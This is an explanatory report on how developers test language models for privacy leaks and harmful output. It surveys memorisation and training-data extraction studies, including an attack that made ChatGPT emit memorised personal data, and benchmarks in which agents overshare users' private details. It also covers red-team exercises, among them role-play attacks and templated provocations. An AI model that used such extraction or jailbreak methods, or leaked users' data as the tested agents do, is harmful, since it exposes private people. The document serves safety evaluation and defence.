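Audits may have made this secrecy worse. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, named LAION as a source for early versions but described the data for a 2024 model only as varied, including synthetic and "filtered publicly available data". The paper suggests that scrutiny of LAION may be one reason. Developers that keep their data private mostly avoid embarrassing discoveries about it. Amazon's letter shows that a company can still publish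 counts without releasing the dataset.

An audit of Common Crawl can show what OpenAI had to filter, but not how much got through. Web data clearly contains home addresses and pornography, which can justify testing for related harms, but the audit can't give a failure rate for GPT-6 Astra. Only someone with access to the filtered data could check whether the filters worked, and even they could miss material they didn't know how to find.

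### From the data to the output

Finding something in the training data does not prove that a model will output it. This evidence is strongest for personal data that a model can repeat word for word. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found that, when given the text preceding each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, a research model reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly.

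Removing a phone number from the data should also work well, because a model can't infer an arbitrary string of digits from general knowledge. It could still guess the number by chance or find it through a web search. However, Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing only some personal data can lead a model to memorise more of what remains.

Sexual and violent content is different because a model can produce it without having seen an example. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) make this argument for image generators in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. The developer removes every training image that shows any concept on a list of unwanted concepts, then trains the model on the rest. The difficulty is deciding which concepts to put on the list.

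If developers filter only CSAM from the training data, the model still learns about children from ordinary photographs and about sexual content from images of adults, and it may combine the two. The filter therefore has to remove either all images of children or all sexually explicit content. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because sexually explicit content is harder to define. They tested whether the filtering worked with a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses.

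Filtering images of children out of training data worked poorly. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 percent of them, which would leave six million in a dataset that had 100 million. The researchers concluded that such filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its model private and none when anyone can download and modify it. Filtering also made the models worse at related subjects such as playgrounds. A broader filter can work better. The researchers cite an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data and then could not get it to draw people, but few users would want an image generator with that limitation.

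Creţu and colleagues tested only image generators, but their argument probably applies at least as well to text. A language model can learn about injuries from medical pages and war reporting, and about suspense from novels, so it could write a gory scene even if a filter had removed every horror story. To prevent this, a developer would also have to remove much of the medicine and history, which would make the model less useful to everyone. A clean dataset is therefore a poor reason to run fewer tests for gore and sexual content.

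## Experiments on personal data leakage

Audits of web data find many home addresses and phone numbers, but a developer still needs to know whether a model will output them. Researchers have tested this since about 2020 by prompting models and comparing the output with training text. More recently, they have studied a different kind of leak, in which an AI system passes on private details that its user gave it. This can happen even if the training data contained no personal data.

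### Why models store some passages

Training adjusts a language model so that it assigns a higher probability to each actual next token in its training text. General patterns of language are enough to predict most text, but they don't help with the digits of a phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting those digits by memorizing them. Repetition strengthens memorization because the model trains on the same passage again with each copy.

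Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of memorisation. The effect of prompt length complicates testing, because a model that looks safe when tested with short prompts can still leak data when given longer ones.

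An earlier paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), gives a formal definition. A string s of N tokens is *extractable* from a model f if there is some prompt c for which

s = argmax f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ of length N

In words, s is the continuation that the model considers most likely after c. The string is *k-eidetic memorised* if it is extractable and at most k documents in the training set X contain it:

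|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

A small k usually indicates a more serious leak. A software licence that appears on thousands of web pages has a large k, and nobody minds if a model can recite it. A private phone number that appears on one page has k = 1, even if the page repeats it several times.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, for memorised training data. They generated 200,000 texts with each of three sampling methods, then ranked the texts by six measures of how likely they were to be memorised. One measure compared how easily the model could predict a text with how well an ordinary file-compression program could compress it. A text that is easy to predict but hard to compress may have been in the training data.

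The researchers took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations and searched for them on Google. OpenAI then checked them against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were unique memorised passages. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. Leaks therefore happen, but these numbers don't measure how often, because the researchers had picked the most suspicious texts.

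In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested a deployed chatbot, the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had not released the model's training data, so they assembled nine terabytes of public web text as a substitute. They counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that text. In a check on recent news articles, they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens.

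With ordinary prompts, only 0.02 percent of the tokens produced by OpenAI's chatbot belonged to passages copied from its training data, less than for any other model the researchers tested. They then found a prompt that made the chatbot drop its conversational style and produce raw web text. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages. Of 15,000 outputs they labelled, 16.9 percent contained memorised personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8 percent contained real personal data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack before publishing and knew of no other deployed model on which it worked.

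In a follow-up, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that the chatbot had already revealed and gave it the beginning of each one. It completed only 3.5 percent exactly, while a sibling model with less training as a chatbot completed 75 percent of the same passages. Training the model to behave as an assistant had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the chatbot had memorised very little.

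### Memory or a good guess

An output can match the training data by coincidence, because language models are good at guessing. The formal definition of extraction doesn't exclude these matches, or cases where the prompt supplies a sentence and asks the model to repeat it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, solve this with a matched comparison. They score passages from the training data by how likely the model is to reproduce them, and then score N similar passages that the model never saw. For a training passage s, they calculate

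p(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as s, then p = 1/1,000. The researchers count s as memorised only if p is no higher than a false-alarm rate they chose in advance.

The experiment used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, so prediction explained very little of the apparent memorisation.

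This is a problem for tests of personal data because email addresses and phone numbers are short. It is worse for email addresses than for phone numbers, because a model can often guess an email address from a name.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract. They call a passage *extractably memorised* only if it passes the matched comparison and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the comparison, but only 12.3 percent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 queries.

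### Is most of it invented?

Sceptics argue that most of the personal data a model outputs is invented. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, make a careful case for a version of this: many apparent leaks are guesses based on clues in the prompt. They measure the clues as

c(s, p) = length of the longest string shared by s and p / length of s

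where s is the personal detail and p is the prompt. If the prompt mentions Anna Berg and the answer is annaberg@gmail.com, the prompt has already given away nearly half of the address.

They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. Almost all of its successes came from prompts that already contained much of the answer, and the success rate was close to zero when the prompt contained less than half of it. The average overlap between prompt and answer was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

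The finding weakens any test that gives a model someone's name and counts a correct email address as a leak. It could also affect the 13.6 percent figure that Subramani, Ghate and Diab reported for a research model, since they too supplied the preceding text. It doesn't explain the ChatGPT result, because those prompts contained no personal details to copy.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to list email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. Only about 0.3 percent of the largest model's answers were real, which they call negligible, but that amounted to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. Some of these were generic business contacts. Even a low rate can affect many people when a model has millions of users. The models were small by current standards, and the study did not cover specialised attacks or fine-tuned models.

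### Fine-tuned and newer models

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's records or a company's support chats. These datasets may contain personal data that was never on the web.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on medical conversations to which they had added invented personal details. They then simulated an attacker who knew only a person's name and could see the probabilities the model gave to each token. The attacker's best 50 guesses included the correct email address 15.85 percent of the time, the correct city 15.74 percent of the time, and the correct date of birth 0.19 percent of the time.

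The first two figures probably include many lucky guesses, because email addresses can be guessed from names and some cities are likely answers for anyone. The result for birth dates is no better than chance, since fifty random guesses among the dates of the past 60 years would include the right one about 0.23 percent of the time. An attacker who also knew something about the person's symptoms or legal troubles could do considerably better than one who knew only the name.

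Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning helps show whether it guessed a personal detail or leaked it from the fine-tuning data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on private records from a Munich hospital, including 26,306 discharge summaries. The names appeared only in the models' inputs, not in the outputs they were trained to produce. The researchers then gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter.

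For the smallest Llama model, the number of exact matches rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 afterwards, but each count included only 15 different names. When the researchers accepted any name from the dataset as a match, the count rose from 9,638 to 11,754. The original model had no access to the records, so it must have guessed common names, and 82 percent of the final count could have arisen without any leak. Repetition also predicted the model's output less well than it does for web text. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model produced it.

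A model can score low on a leakage test and still retain personal data, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Sleeping Secrets*. They taught six small open models pairs of names and email addresses, then trained the models on unrelated text until they recalled fewer pairs. Further fine-tuning on the models' own answers raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a control test, the same fine-tuning raised recall from 42 to 63 percent in a model that had seen the pairs and had no effect on one that had not. The method was much less effective when the pairs were random or when the researchers had deliberately trained the model to forget them. Still, a company that releases a model for others to fine-tune can't assume that a low leakage score at release will stay low.

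Commercial chatbots also contain long passages of their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim passages of the first Harry Potter book from four of them. The longest was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 words for GPT-4.1. This shows that recent safety training hasn't removed all memorised text. It doesn't show that the same models would reveal an address from a single page, because a bestseller appears on the web many times.

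### Is it already public?

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues regard some of GPT-2's output as a privacy violation, despite the other common objection, that anything a model learned from the web was already public. GPT-2's training data did come from the public web, and they found the extracted details there with a search engine. But one person had posted a name, address and phone number as contact information for a software project, and GPT-2 reproduced them in an unrelated text.

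Their reasoning relies on *contextual integrity*, the scholar Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. To judge a disclosure, one asks who is passing on what, to whom and on what terms. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy in conversations between AI agents, gives the example of patients, who expect to share medical data with a doctor but don't expect a bank's loan officer to see it.

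By this standard, a model can still violate someone's privacy by repeating public information. A programmer who publishes a phone number for questions about software has not agreed to a chatbot giving it to a stalker. The leak is less serious, though, if anyone can find the number in seconds with a search engine, because the model then adds little to the danger. It adds more when the page is obscure or no longer online, or when the model combines details from several places.

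The objection has no force at all for information that was never public, such as the contents of someone's inbox.

### Leaks from the user's own data

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks using other software, such as email, calendars and documents. It needs access to private information to be useful, and it can send that information to the wrong person even if no one attacks it.

In an example from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recruiter asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, using material from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent found a background-check record and included sensitive details from it that the manager did not need.

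Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents on 936 tasks of this kind. For each task, they specified which details the agent could share and which it had to withhold, and they checked these choices against privacy laws and policies. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers ran each task five times and counted it as a leak if any run leaked, the rates rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. The same model's rate could also differ by more than 10 points depending on the agent framework, the software surrounding the model.

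The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others:

| Type of data | Average leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Credit card details | 17.1% |
| Social security numbers | 29.4% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

A developer who tested only with card and social security numbers would therefore get results that are far too favourable. These are also the easiest details to test with, because a program can recognise their format.

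*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found a similar spread among 15 agents that could see a user's messages, calendar, shopping list and other apps. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same list. The average leakage rate over 117 scenarios was 67.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 percent.

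Goel and Gurevych used a search program that kept the scenarios in which other agents had leaked, and Guo and colleagues reworded their tasks to make oversharing more likely. Their figures therefore don't estimate how often agents leak in daily use, and are better for comparing agents than for predicting harm. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, reports lower rates, with violations in 15.8 to 50.9 percent of cases.

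*CI-Work* also found that agents that passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more. This trade-off may be avoidable. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it was supposed to share in 81.2 percent of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, a higher rate than several agents that leaked far more often. Three simple safeguards also reduced leakage by 33 to 36 points on the tasks that agents attempted and made the agents more useful.

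### What a reader can infer

An assistant can reveal private information without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, and a travel coordinator who reads the request can infer that the user has diabetes.

They built 950 test cases around assistants with a memory of the user's past activity. In the cases they scored for privacy, the assistant could complete the task without using anything related to the sensitive information. A second model then read only the incoming message and the assistant's reply, and made three guesses about the user's health, religion or finances. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the sensitive memories and subtracted that success rate:

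inferred leakage = success rate with the sensitive memories − success rate without them

The next table shows the share of cases where at least one of five replies leaked. Inferred leaks can include those where the assistant named the condition outright.

| Model | Stated outright, ordinary instructions | Inferred, ordinary instructions | Stated outright, privacy instructions | Inferred, privacy instructions |
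|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Telling the assistants to protect privacy nearly eliminated outright disclosure in three of the five models, with little loss in task performance. With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol would have scored perfectly on a test that searched the replies for words such as "diabetes", even though the reader could still identify the condition or circumstance in a quarter of cases.

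Models can also draw such inferences themselves from text that seems harmless. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News from their posts. The model didn't need to have memorised anything about these people, so removing names and addresses from its training data would do little to prevent this. The agent could use clues in the posts and search the internet for the rest.

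The accuracy of a model's inferences about a user depends on the attribute. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored the statements that GPT-5.2 Thinking presented as fact about its users after talking to them. About 93 percent of its statements about the languages they used received one of the top two scores, compared with 58 percent of those about where they lived. A wrong inference can still hurt someone if the recipient believes it.

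### What refusal tests miss

The simplest test for personal data leakage is to ask the model for someone's data, for example with "Give me this person's home address." The model passes if it refuses. This is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot would help a stalker who asks openly, and it matters more for chatbots that can search the web. It does not measure memorisation or careless disclosure.

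A model can refuse to give a person's address and still have it stored. The GPT-3.5 chatbot completed only 3.5 percent of passages that it had certainly memorised, so its behaviour under ordinary prompts revealed little about its training data. A model that has never seen the address may also invent one, which fails the refusal test without revealing any stored data. The invented address or phone number may still belong to somebody, but that problem needs a different solution.

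Refusal is even less relevant to agents, because nobody asks for the private detail. Guo and colleagues rejected any task that explicitly requested protected information. The recruiter's request was legitimate, and refusing it would have been a different kind of failure. The agent needed to write the update and leave out the background check.

Goel and Gurevych separate refusal from restraint by calculating

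L_eng = L / (1 − R)

where L is the share of scenarios with a leak and R is the share that the agent refused. One agent leaked in only 18.8 percent of scenarios, which looks good until one notices that it refused 41.9 percent of them. It leaked in 32.4 percent of the tasks it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused just 1.7 percent, so its low leakage rate came almost entirely from choosing what to share.

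A developer who wants to cover personal data therefore needs at least four kinds of test:

| What the test measures | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Asks openly for a private person's details | The model helps to find or reveal them |
| Memorisation | Supplies the start of a training passage | The model completes it more reliably than similar passages it never saw |
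| Careless disclosure | Gives an agent an ordinary task and access to private information | The agent sends private details to someone who should not have them |
| Inference | Shows a reader only the assistant's reply | The reader can work out a private fact |

Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) surveyed research on privacy in agents in *Agents That Know Too Much* and found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. Developers can test for memorisation more easily than outsiders because they have the training data and the model as it was before chatbot training. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers test how often a model completes real training passages, and think this would probably have been easy to do on the original version of GPT-3.5.

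## Red-team exercises with free choice of topic

Researchers who study leakage decide in advance to look for personal data. In more open red-team exercises, the attackers choose the harm themselves. Their choices may reveal where a model is weakest, because they can pursue whatever works, but those choices also depend on who the attackers are, how the developer pays them and what the instructions suggest.

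### Anthropic's crowdworkers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers through two online job marketplaces. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the workers made 38,961 attempts to "make the AI behave badly". They saw a short list of example topics but could choose their own. The researchers asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attempt.

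After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define "harmful". At the end of the conversation, usually after one to four turns, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, typically each on a different topic.

The researchers also worried about upsetting the workers. On the advice of people who had managed content moderation at technology companies, they encouraged workers to avoid topics they found too upsetting and made no topic compulsory. This probably reduced the number of attacks involving the most disturbing subjects.

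The researchers had 1,000 transcripts tagged by topic to find out what the workers had tried. Half came from a model that Anthropic had prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and half from one it had trained further on human feedback. Three reviewers read each transcript, and each reviewer could apply up to two of Anthropic's 20 tags. The five most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour, and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, terrorism, animal abuse, and sexual exploitation and human trafficking.

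The violence tag groups gory stories with incitement and with requests for advice on committing violence, which formed one cluster in the full dataset.

Ganguli and colleagues used software to map the full dataset, with similar transcripts placed close together, and found a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal data, or 2.4 percent of all attacks. They checked some of the addresses that the assistant had given and found that it had invented them. They could not easily verify the social security and driving licence numbers. A worker could therefore have reported a successful attack without any real person's data leaking.

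### Why workers chose these topics

About 50 people wrote roughly 80 percent of the attacks, an average of about 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. One prolific worker with an interest in personal data could have written most of the 916 attacks in the personal-data cluster, and one who disliked the subject could have left the cluster much smaller.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, the larger of the two marketplaces, earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused templates such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". By changing X and Y, a worker could produce dozens of attacks meant to elicit offensive language with almost no thought.

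The workers also differed from many current chatbot users. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 82 percent were white and none was under 25, so the exercise had little input from anyone close in age to a teenage user. Workers judged whether the assistant had said something bad, not whether its reply was suitable for a child. Their ratings are therefore not evidence about violent material shown to minors.

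Among the five most common tags, workers succeeded relatively more often with non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, than with discrimination or hate speech. Their favourite topics were not the ones where they succeeded most, which suggests that they did not simply follow the model's weaknesses.

Some weaknesses never appeared in the data. The models had learned from Python code, but nobody asked them for a malicious program. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the model trained on human feedback would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character. The released dataset did not include this type of attack.

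Researchers could partly correct the imbalance by counting how many people tried each topic instead of how many attacks they made, because the released transcripts include an anonymous number for each worker. This would reduce the influence of the 50 most active workers but would not fill in data on topics that workers avoided.

Free choice produced some surprises. The map included small clusters about animal abuse and subtle ways to obtain misinformation, and reviewers often used the tag "Other". Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open exercises with attacks based on a taxonomy, which seems right. The number of attacks on a harm in an open exercise is a poor guide to how much testing that harm needs.

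### How many attacks succeeded

Workers reported success in about 35 percent of attacks. To check such ratings, three reviewers rated each of the 1,000 sampled transcripts on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and Pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

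Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The researchers call this "poor to fair agreement".

If every rater calls 35 percent of attacks successful, two raters would agree by chance 54.5 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 then implies that they agree about 77 percent of the time overall, and that one rater would reject roughly a third of the attacks another counts as successes.

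Even if every rater agreed, a developer could learn almost nothing from the success rate for a rare topic, because so few transcripts cover it. If ten of the 1,000 transcripts concerned child abuse and three of those attacks succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7 to 65 percent.

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter later sorted the whole dataset into broad risk groups in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024). They counted 12,397 malicious uses, 9,907 attacks involving discrimination or hate, and 1,713 "information hazards", which include private and other sensitive information. Their software could not assign 11,365 attacks, or 29 percent, to any topic. If only the top rating counts as success, 28 percent of the malicious-use attacks succeeded, compared with 21 percent for discrimination and hate and 18 percent for information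 hazards.

The last figure is weak evidence that the models protected private information relatively well, because workers usually could not tell a real address from an invented one. Harandizadeh and colleagues also found that Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies for harmfulness, rated successful information-hazard attacks as less harmful than the others. Those ratings may be fair if many of the details were invented, but they would be wrong for real ones.

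### Prompts that were not harmful

Anthropic used conversations of the same kind in its Helpful and Harmless dataset, which other developers have used to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited this dataset and sorted its red-team prompts into ten clusters. Privacy, sexual content and violence each had a cluster. Another, labelled "irrelevant", contained prompts that would not lead a model to say anything harmful, such as a question about whether time only flows forward.

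Such questions are unsurprising, since workers had no definition of harm. They still matter for coverage, because the alphabet soup question and a request for violent sexual material each count as one attack.

The auditors then labelled about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as the less harmful of two:

| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model declined or explained the problem | 11.8% |
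| Unhelpful: the model misunderstood, repeated the question or wrote nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

A model trained on these preferences therefore sees few examples of a good refusal. The workers' choice of topics can also affect its behaviour. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the red-team prompts than in the ordinary requests for help. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the dataset and found that this could make models refuse harmless questions, more so for some demographic groups than for others.

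### A model that attacks on request

Language models can write attacks far faster than people can, and a developer can direct them to a particular harm by changing one line. In their DeepMind experiment, Perez and colleagues first collected general questions, then changed the heading given to the attacking model to "List of questions that inquire about a person's phone number" and generated 100,000 questions. They did the same for three other kinds of personal data and searched the chatbot's replies for matching patterns.

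| Data requested | Replies containing it | Different items | Items also in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Social security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32, of which 31 looked fake |
| Home addresses | 1 | 1 | None; it looked invented |

About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines, such as those for suicide prevention and poison control. Another 72, including real mobile numbers, appeared only once in the training data. Unlike Anthropic's workers, the researchers had the training data, so they could separate invented details from possible leaks.

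Perez and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was unlikely to give out valid home addresses. That conclusion depends on their search pattern, which could have missed addresses in unusual formats. Still, the experiment produced 400,000 questions about personal data, whereas Anthropic's much larger group of human attackers made 916 attempts.

The same researchers looked for leaks in the chatbot's replies to half a million general questions. They found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training text. Some contained familiar quotations, and one copied a blogger's list of favourite books. A general exercise can reveal memorisation by accident, but it is an inefficient way to test for leaks of personal data such as phone numbers.

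The experiment also includes one of the few direct comparisons of questions written by people and by a model. The human questions came from an earlier dataset in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. Of the human questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of the model's initial questions. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset, so people and the model had found partly different failures, although both were looking for offensive language.

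### Choosing from a menu at DEF CON

Public events usually let attackers choose from a list of challenges. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes the first such public event for models from leading AI companies, held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a cybersecurity conference. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations by 2,244 people on 21 challenges.

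| Challenge | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | 13.5% |
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 9.5% |
| Give an employee administrator access | 1,378 | 7.9% |
| Explain how to watch someone secretly | 1,114 | 6.4% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 3.0% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 1.1% |

The credit card challenge may have been popular because it had a definite answer and participants were collecting points towards a prize. It tested whether a model would reveal a secret that the organisers had planted. This is closer to testing whether an agent protects its user's data than whether a model reveals a stranger's details from its training text.

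None of the 21 challenges at the DEF CON 31 AI Village's red-team event concerned sexual content or gore, so the event produced no measurements of either. The organisers based the exercise on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to their summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Participants chose which challenges to attempt, but the Blueprint had already shaped the list. In a later and even narrower event in Singapore, participants from nine countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*.

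### Four sets of conversations compared

For *STAR*, researchers at Google DeepMind compared samples from the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises with a sample from their own exercise, in which they assigned each attacker a rule to break. They added a fourth sample, of real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Software sorted all four samples into 20 clusters. The next table gives each cluster's share of each sample.

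| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Creative writing and sexually explicit text | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Personal and financial data, including celebrities' | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

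The share for personal data ranges from 0.2 to 13 percent, mostly because the organisers asked for different things. STAR's attackers spent much of their time on hate speech and stereotypes because the researchers had assigned them these topics. DEF CON's participants could win points for obtaining a credit card number.

Sexual content was more common among the attacks in Anthropic's exercise than the tags for child abuse and sexual exploitation might suggest. The two can differ because the sexual-content cluster also includes adult fiction and other creative writing. Developers can't get a usable estimate of how often the workers sought sexual content about children from either the tags or the cluster.

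*STAR* concludes that open instructions do not produce broader coverage than specific ones. The Anthropic data support this conclusion, because workers with almost complete freedom still concentrated on a few subjects. The DEF CON data support it less strongly, because participants chose from a fixed list. The exercises also used different models and attackers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

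### Human and automated attackers

Automated attackers have improved greatly since 2022. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated methods succeeded more often than people on most of the challenges it examined, though people sometimes did better on those that needed creative reasoning. Every challenge had a set goal, so the results don't show which harms people or automated attackers would have chosen to look for.

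Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine the choice of topic more directly in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 38 human and 190 automated exercises and found that both kinds depended on instructions that people had written. They then had a language model rewrite the instructions from five human exercises, including Anthropic's, to name different harms in more or less detail. An automated attacker followed the 45 resulting versions, making 22,500 attacks on five models.

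The instructions affected how often attacks succeeded. A typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change in the model under attack (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. The success rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they did not. The effects of examples and definitions are less certain, because the original instructions also differed in other ways.

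A model could look safer when the instructions named a specific harm. With GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned only "physical harm". The rate fell to 5.3 percent when they named a specific danger, such as making the poison ricin, apparently because this triggered more refusals. A developer who tests only with explicit requests could miss failures that vaguer requests would reveal.

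Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", and that a report should disclose the attackers' instructions. Their experiment supports this for success rates, but it is less direct evidence about choice of topic because the instructions always named a harm. Those harms were physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, rather than personal data or gore.

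Some developers may try to widen the range of prompts an automated attacker uses by giving it a persona. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of an expert red teamer or an ordinary user. The operator can choose a persona or let the system generate one. A developer could presumably specify a 13-year-old who likes horror stories, which would bring gore into the test.

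## What public test sets contain

Researchers often test models with a public test set, a fixed list of prompts that anyone can download. Its writers have already chosen the harms, so anyone can check its coverage by counting the prompts in each category. In practice the counting is awkward, because test sets define their categories differently and one prompt can fit several.

### Ten older test sets

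In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted 3,656 prompts from ten earlier test sets into a single taxonomy. They worked as follows:

1. They pooled the categories of the older sets and split the broad ones. "Illegal activities", for example, became narrower categories such as fraud and animal-related crimes.
2. They gave GPT-4 each prompt along with the list of categories and asked for the one that fitted. GPT-4 could also answer "Others", and the instructions told it to do so whenever it was unsure.
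3. Four of the researchers read the prompts under "Others" and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one.
4. They repeated the process until all four agreed that the taxonomy needed no more changes.

This produced 44 categories, with an average of about 83 prompts each. Hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had many more prompts than most categories, while personal data violations, self-harm and animal-related crimes had few. Fraud had about three times as many prompts as self-harm.

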